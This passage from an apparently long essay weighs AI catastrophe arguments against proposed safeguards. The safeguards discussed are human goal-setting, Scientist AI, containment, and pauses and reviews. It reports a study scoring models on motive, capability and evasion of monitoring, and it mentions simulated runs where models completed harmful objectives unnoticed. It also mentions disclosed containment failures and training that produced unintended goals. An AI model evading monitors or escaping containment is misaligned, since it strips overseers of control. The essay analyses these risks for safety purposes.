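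A doctor who asks ChatGPT for a second opinion still makes the decision, so the 76% shows that use is wide but doesn't show that doctors are delegating decisions. Average adoption is also the wrong measure of catastrophic risk, because one army or company might be enough to cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that regulators introduced automatic trading halts after the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs are thought to have played a part. Such halts are a good way to deal with accidents that people can recover from.

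### Experiments as a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much valuable knowledge can come only from experiments in the world, including experiments on people, and that societies won't and shouldn't let machines speed these up at will. The effect is easy to calculate. If f is the share of a project's time that machines can't shorten, and they do the rest k times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

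Suppose a drug takes two years to design and six years to test on patients, so f, the share of the time that machines don't shorten, is 0.75. If machines do the design work ten times as fast, the project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. If f is 0.1, it goes about 5.3 times as fast. Experiments in AI research run on computers, so f may be much lower there than in medicine, though researchers still have to wait for long training runs.

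The AI Futures Project replies that machines may come to need far fewer experiments. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. This is a good reply for skills that people learn quickly, but it is less convincing for drugs. If a side effect takes five years to appear, no one can observe it sooner, although better models of the body might predict some of these effects.

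In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts much earlier. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

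Other evidence points the same way but is hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market launch that each new version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. But if writing code used to take a third of researchers' time and now took none, research would go only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's figures for agent-workdays measure time rather than results. In Good's argument, this is all evidence that s is rising, but nobody has measured d well.

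### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 several leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should leave to machines. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future". He said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing all control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch".

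On November 25, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that these remarks were aimed at a view common inside Anthropic. According to her sources, some employees there think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once statistics show machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all.

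Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the full text, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints, he distinguishes governing from carrying out tasks and calls it "a terrible idea" to turn government over to AI. He writes that defenders of autocracy have always claimed it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

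On tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, Amodei calls his view "mixed". He expects automation to save many lives, but gives four reasons for limits:

- AI that builds the next AI with too little supervision might improve faster than people can control.
- Some uses may need to slow down or stop so that workers have time to adapt.
- People may not be able to trust AI's work on making AI safe.
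- People may prefer to do some things themselves, even if machines do them better.

He accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

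Amodei's distinction answers the comparison to self-driving cars well. People largely agree on what good driving is, so accident statistics can show whether humans or machines drive better. But people disagree about how to divide wealth or when to go to war, so no record of success could settle who should decide. His reply does not mention his February remark about life-critical cases, but he could consistently say that the remark was about tasks.

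The distinction works less well if machines take over governing one task at a time. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the money better than any competitor that relies on people. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. If this happened across the economy, people could lose control of it without anyone having decided that they should.

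Ball opposes this outcome. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that many in the industry accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. In their statements, Wang and Altman also reject the outcome, but they don't say which tasks their companies would refuse to automate to avoid it.

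### Whether machines will have goals that people would reject

The premise about goals may be too pessimistic. Language models learn human values from human text, and companies then train them to accept oversight. The machines most likely to become powerful would then be among the least likely to have terrible goals.

The CoinRun agent and the o3 experiments show that training can produce behavior its designers didn't intend, though both involved low-stakes settings. Some of the people responsible for training the most advanced models are not confident that they can prevent this in future systems. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), one says that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", where alignment means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. These employees know the technology well, but they are predicting the behavior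 of systems that nobody has observed.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to measure the danger in 13 current models. They scored each model for unwanted motives, for the ability to do harm and for the ability to evade monitoring, and then multiplied the scores:

risk score = motive × capability × evasion

For example, a model with invented scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 has a risk score of 0.2. If its evasion score falls to 0.05, its risk score falls to 0.02, even though it is as capable as before. The researchers then tested the models in 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. Models with higher risk scores tended to fail more often (the correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities,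 but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to differences in evasion.

Thirteen models are a small sample, and several came from one family. Huang and colleagues also built the simulated cases from the same categories as the scores, which makes the scores more likely to match the failures. The overall correlation was only 0.57 when they compared scores and failures for each model in each scenario, instead of averaging each model's failures across scenarios. The results come from simulations, not real disasters, but they support the idea that capability alone is a poor guide to risk and that reducing any one of the three factors helps.

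### Keeping the choice of problems and goals

The simplest proposal is for people to keep choosing the problems and the ultimate goals, while machines decide only how to pursue them. This is meant to keep machines from acting on goals people would reject, which is a premise of the argument for catastrophe. It also leaves some of the largest decisions to people. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most tasks in the future will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

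Having people set the goals doesn't prevent a machine from achieving a goal with harmful results, because people can still choose or state the goal badly. It also means missing some discoveries. In the Berkeley battery laboratory, the model identified an impurity that might be improving the conductivity, but its instructions prioritized a different material.

Supervision also takes time. Reviewing 1,000 decisions a day for 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours, and they probably wouldn't catch much. To save time, supervisors could review only changes to the machine's problem or goal, which are rarer, but a machine can also do serious harm through the means it chooses.

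### Machines that predict but do not act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, but it would have no goals in the world and take no actions. People could use it for research, or to check what an AI agent is about to do. The design is meant to make the premises about decisions and goals false.

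As a check, it would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over all the theories that fit the evidence:

P(harm) = P(theory 1) × P(harm if theory 1 is true) + P(theory 2) × P(harm if theory 2 is true) + …

Suppose one theory has a 90% chance of being true, and under it an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a 10% chance of being true, and under it the chance of harm is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a rule that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop this one, but a system that relied only on the likelier theory would allow it.

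A Scientist AI would have to approximate when answering complicated questions, because there are far too many theories to average over, and its errors might hide the danger. Its owners would also give up much of what makes agents valuable, and some would be tempted to turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop with tools. It could still help someone invent a black ball unless it also refused to answer dangerous questions.

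### Limits on open-ended systems

A system that keeps inventing new goals is harder to test, because its goals may change after it has passed every test. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity. Developers can restrict the goals such a system may set, have people review new ones, and repeat the safety tests as the system changes. These measures mainly weaken the premise about goals, but they also make surprises less likely.

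The robot that took up lock-picking shows why harmful goals are hard to rule out in advance. Its makers could forbid lock-picking once they had thought of it, but they let the robot describe new goals in order to get ones they had not thought of. They could instead permit only goals on an approved list, which is safer, but the robot could then pursue only goals they had already thought of. A filter that screens new goals by their likely effects would be less restrictive, but it would have to predict those effects.

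### Contained environments

Developers can also run a machine without access to the internet, money or laboratory equipment. This weakens the premise that machines will make decisions with large effects, because even a bad plan can do little damage in a sealed environment. However, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed containment failures in 2026.

Containment slows research, since a machine that can't reach a laboratory can't test a drug. Even perfect containment works only until people use what the machine produces. If someone takes its design for a financial system or a pathogen out of the sealed environment, the danger gets out too. Someone therefore has to judge whether the output is safe before it leaves, which may be the hardest part.

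### Pauses and reviews before release

Pauses and reviews challenge the premise that people can't judge machines in time, because they give people more time to do so. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It now reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. It also has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system lets people act faster, but they still have to notice and understand the problem first.

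Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short in alignment tests. Governments can intervene too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the US government twice restricted or delayed access to advanced models in the summer.

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it can pause for two months and stay ahead, but if it pauses for six, a less careful company may overtake it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly see the race as one that no company can safely slow by itself, and that they are calling on governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes.

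A general slowdown would also delay medicines and other benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and they prefer to make society more resilient. The harm from a slowdown would be serious if they are right about how fast AI will advance, but there may be little time to build resilience if the AI Futures Project is right instead.

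Ball wants governments to coordinate internationally, and asked whether he should be jealous if another country is faster to build machines that it can't control either. According to Exame, in the same week President Donald Trump publicly dismissed the existential risk and said his priority was to keep America's lead over China.
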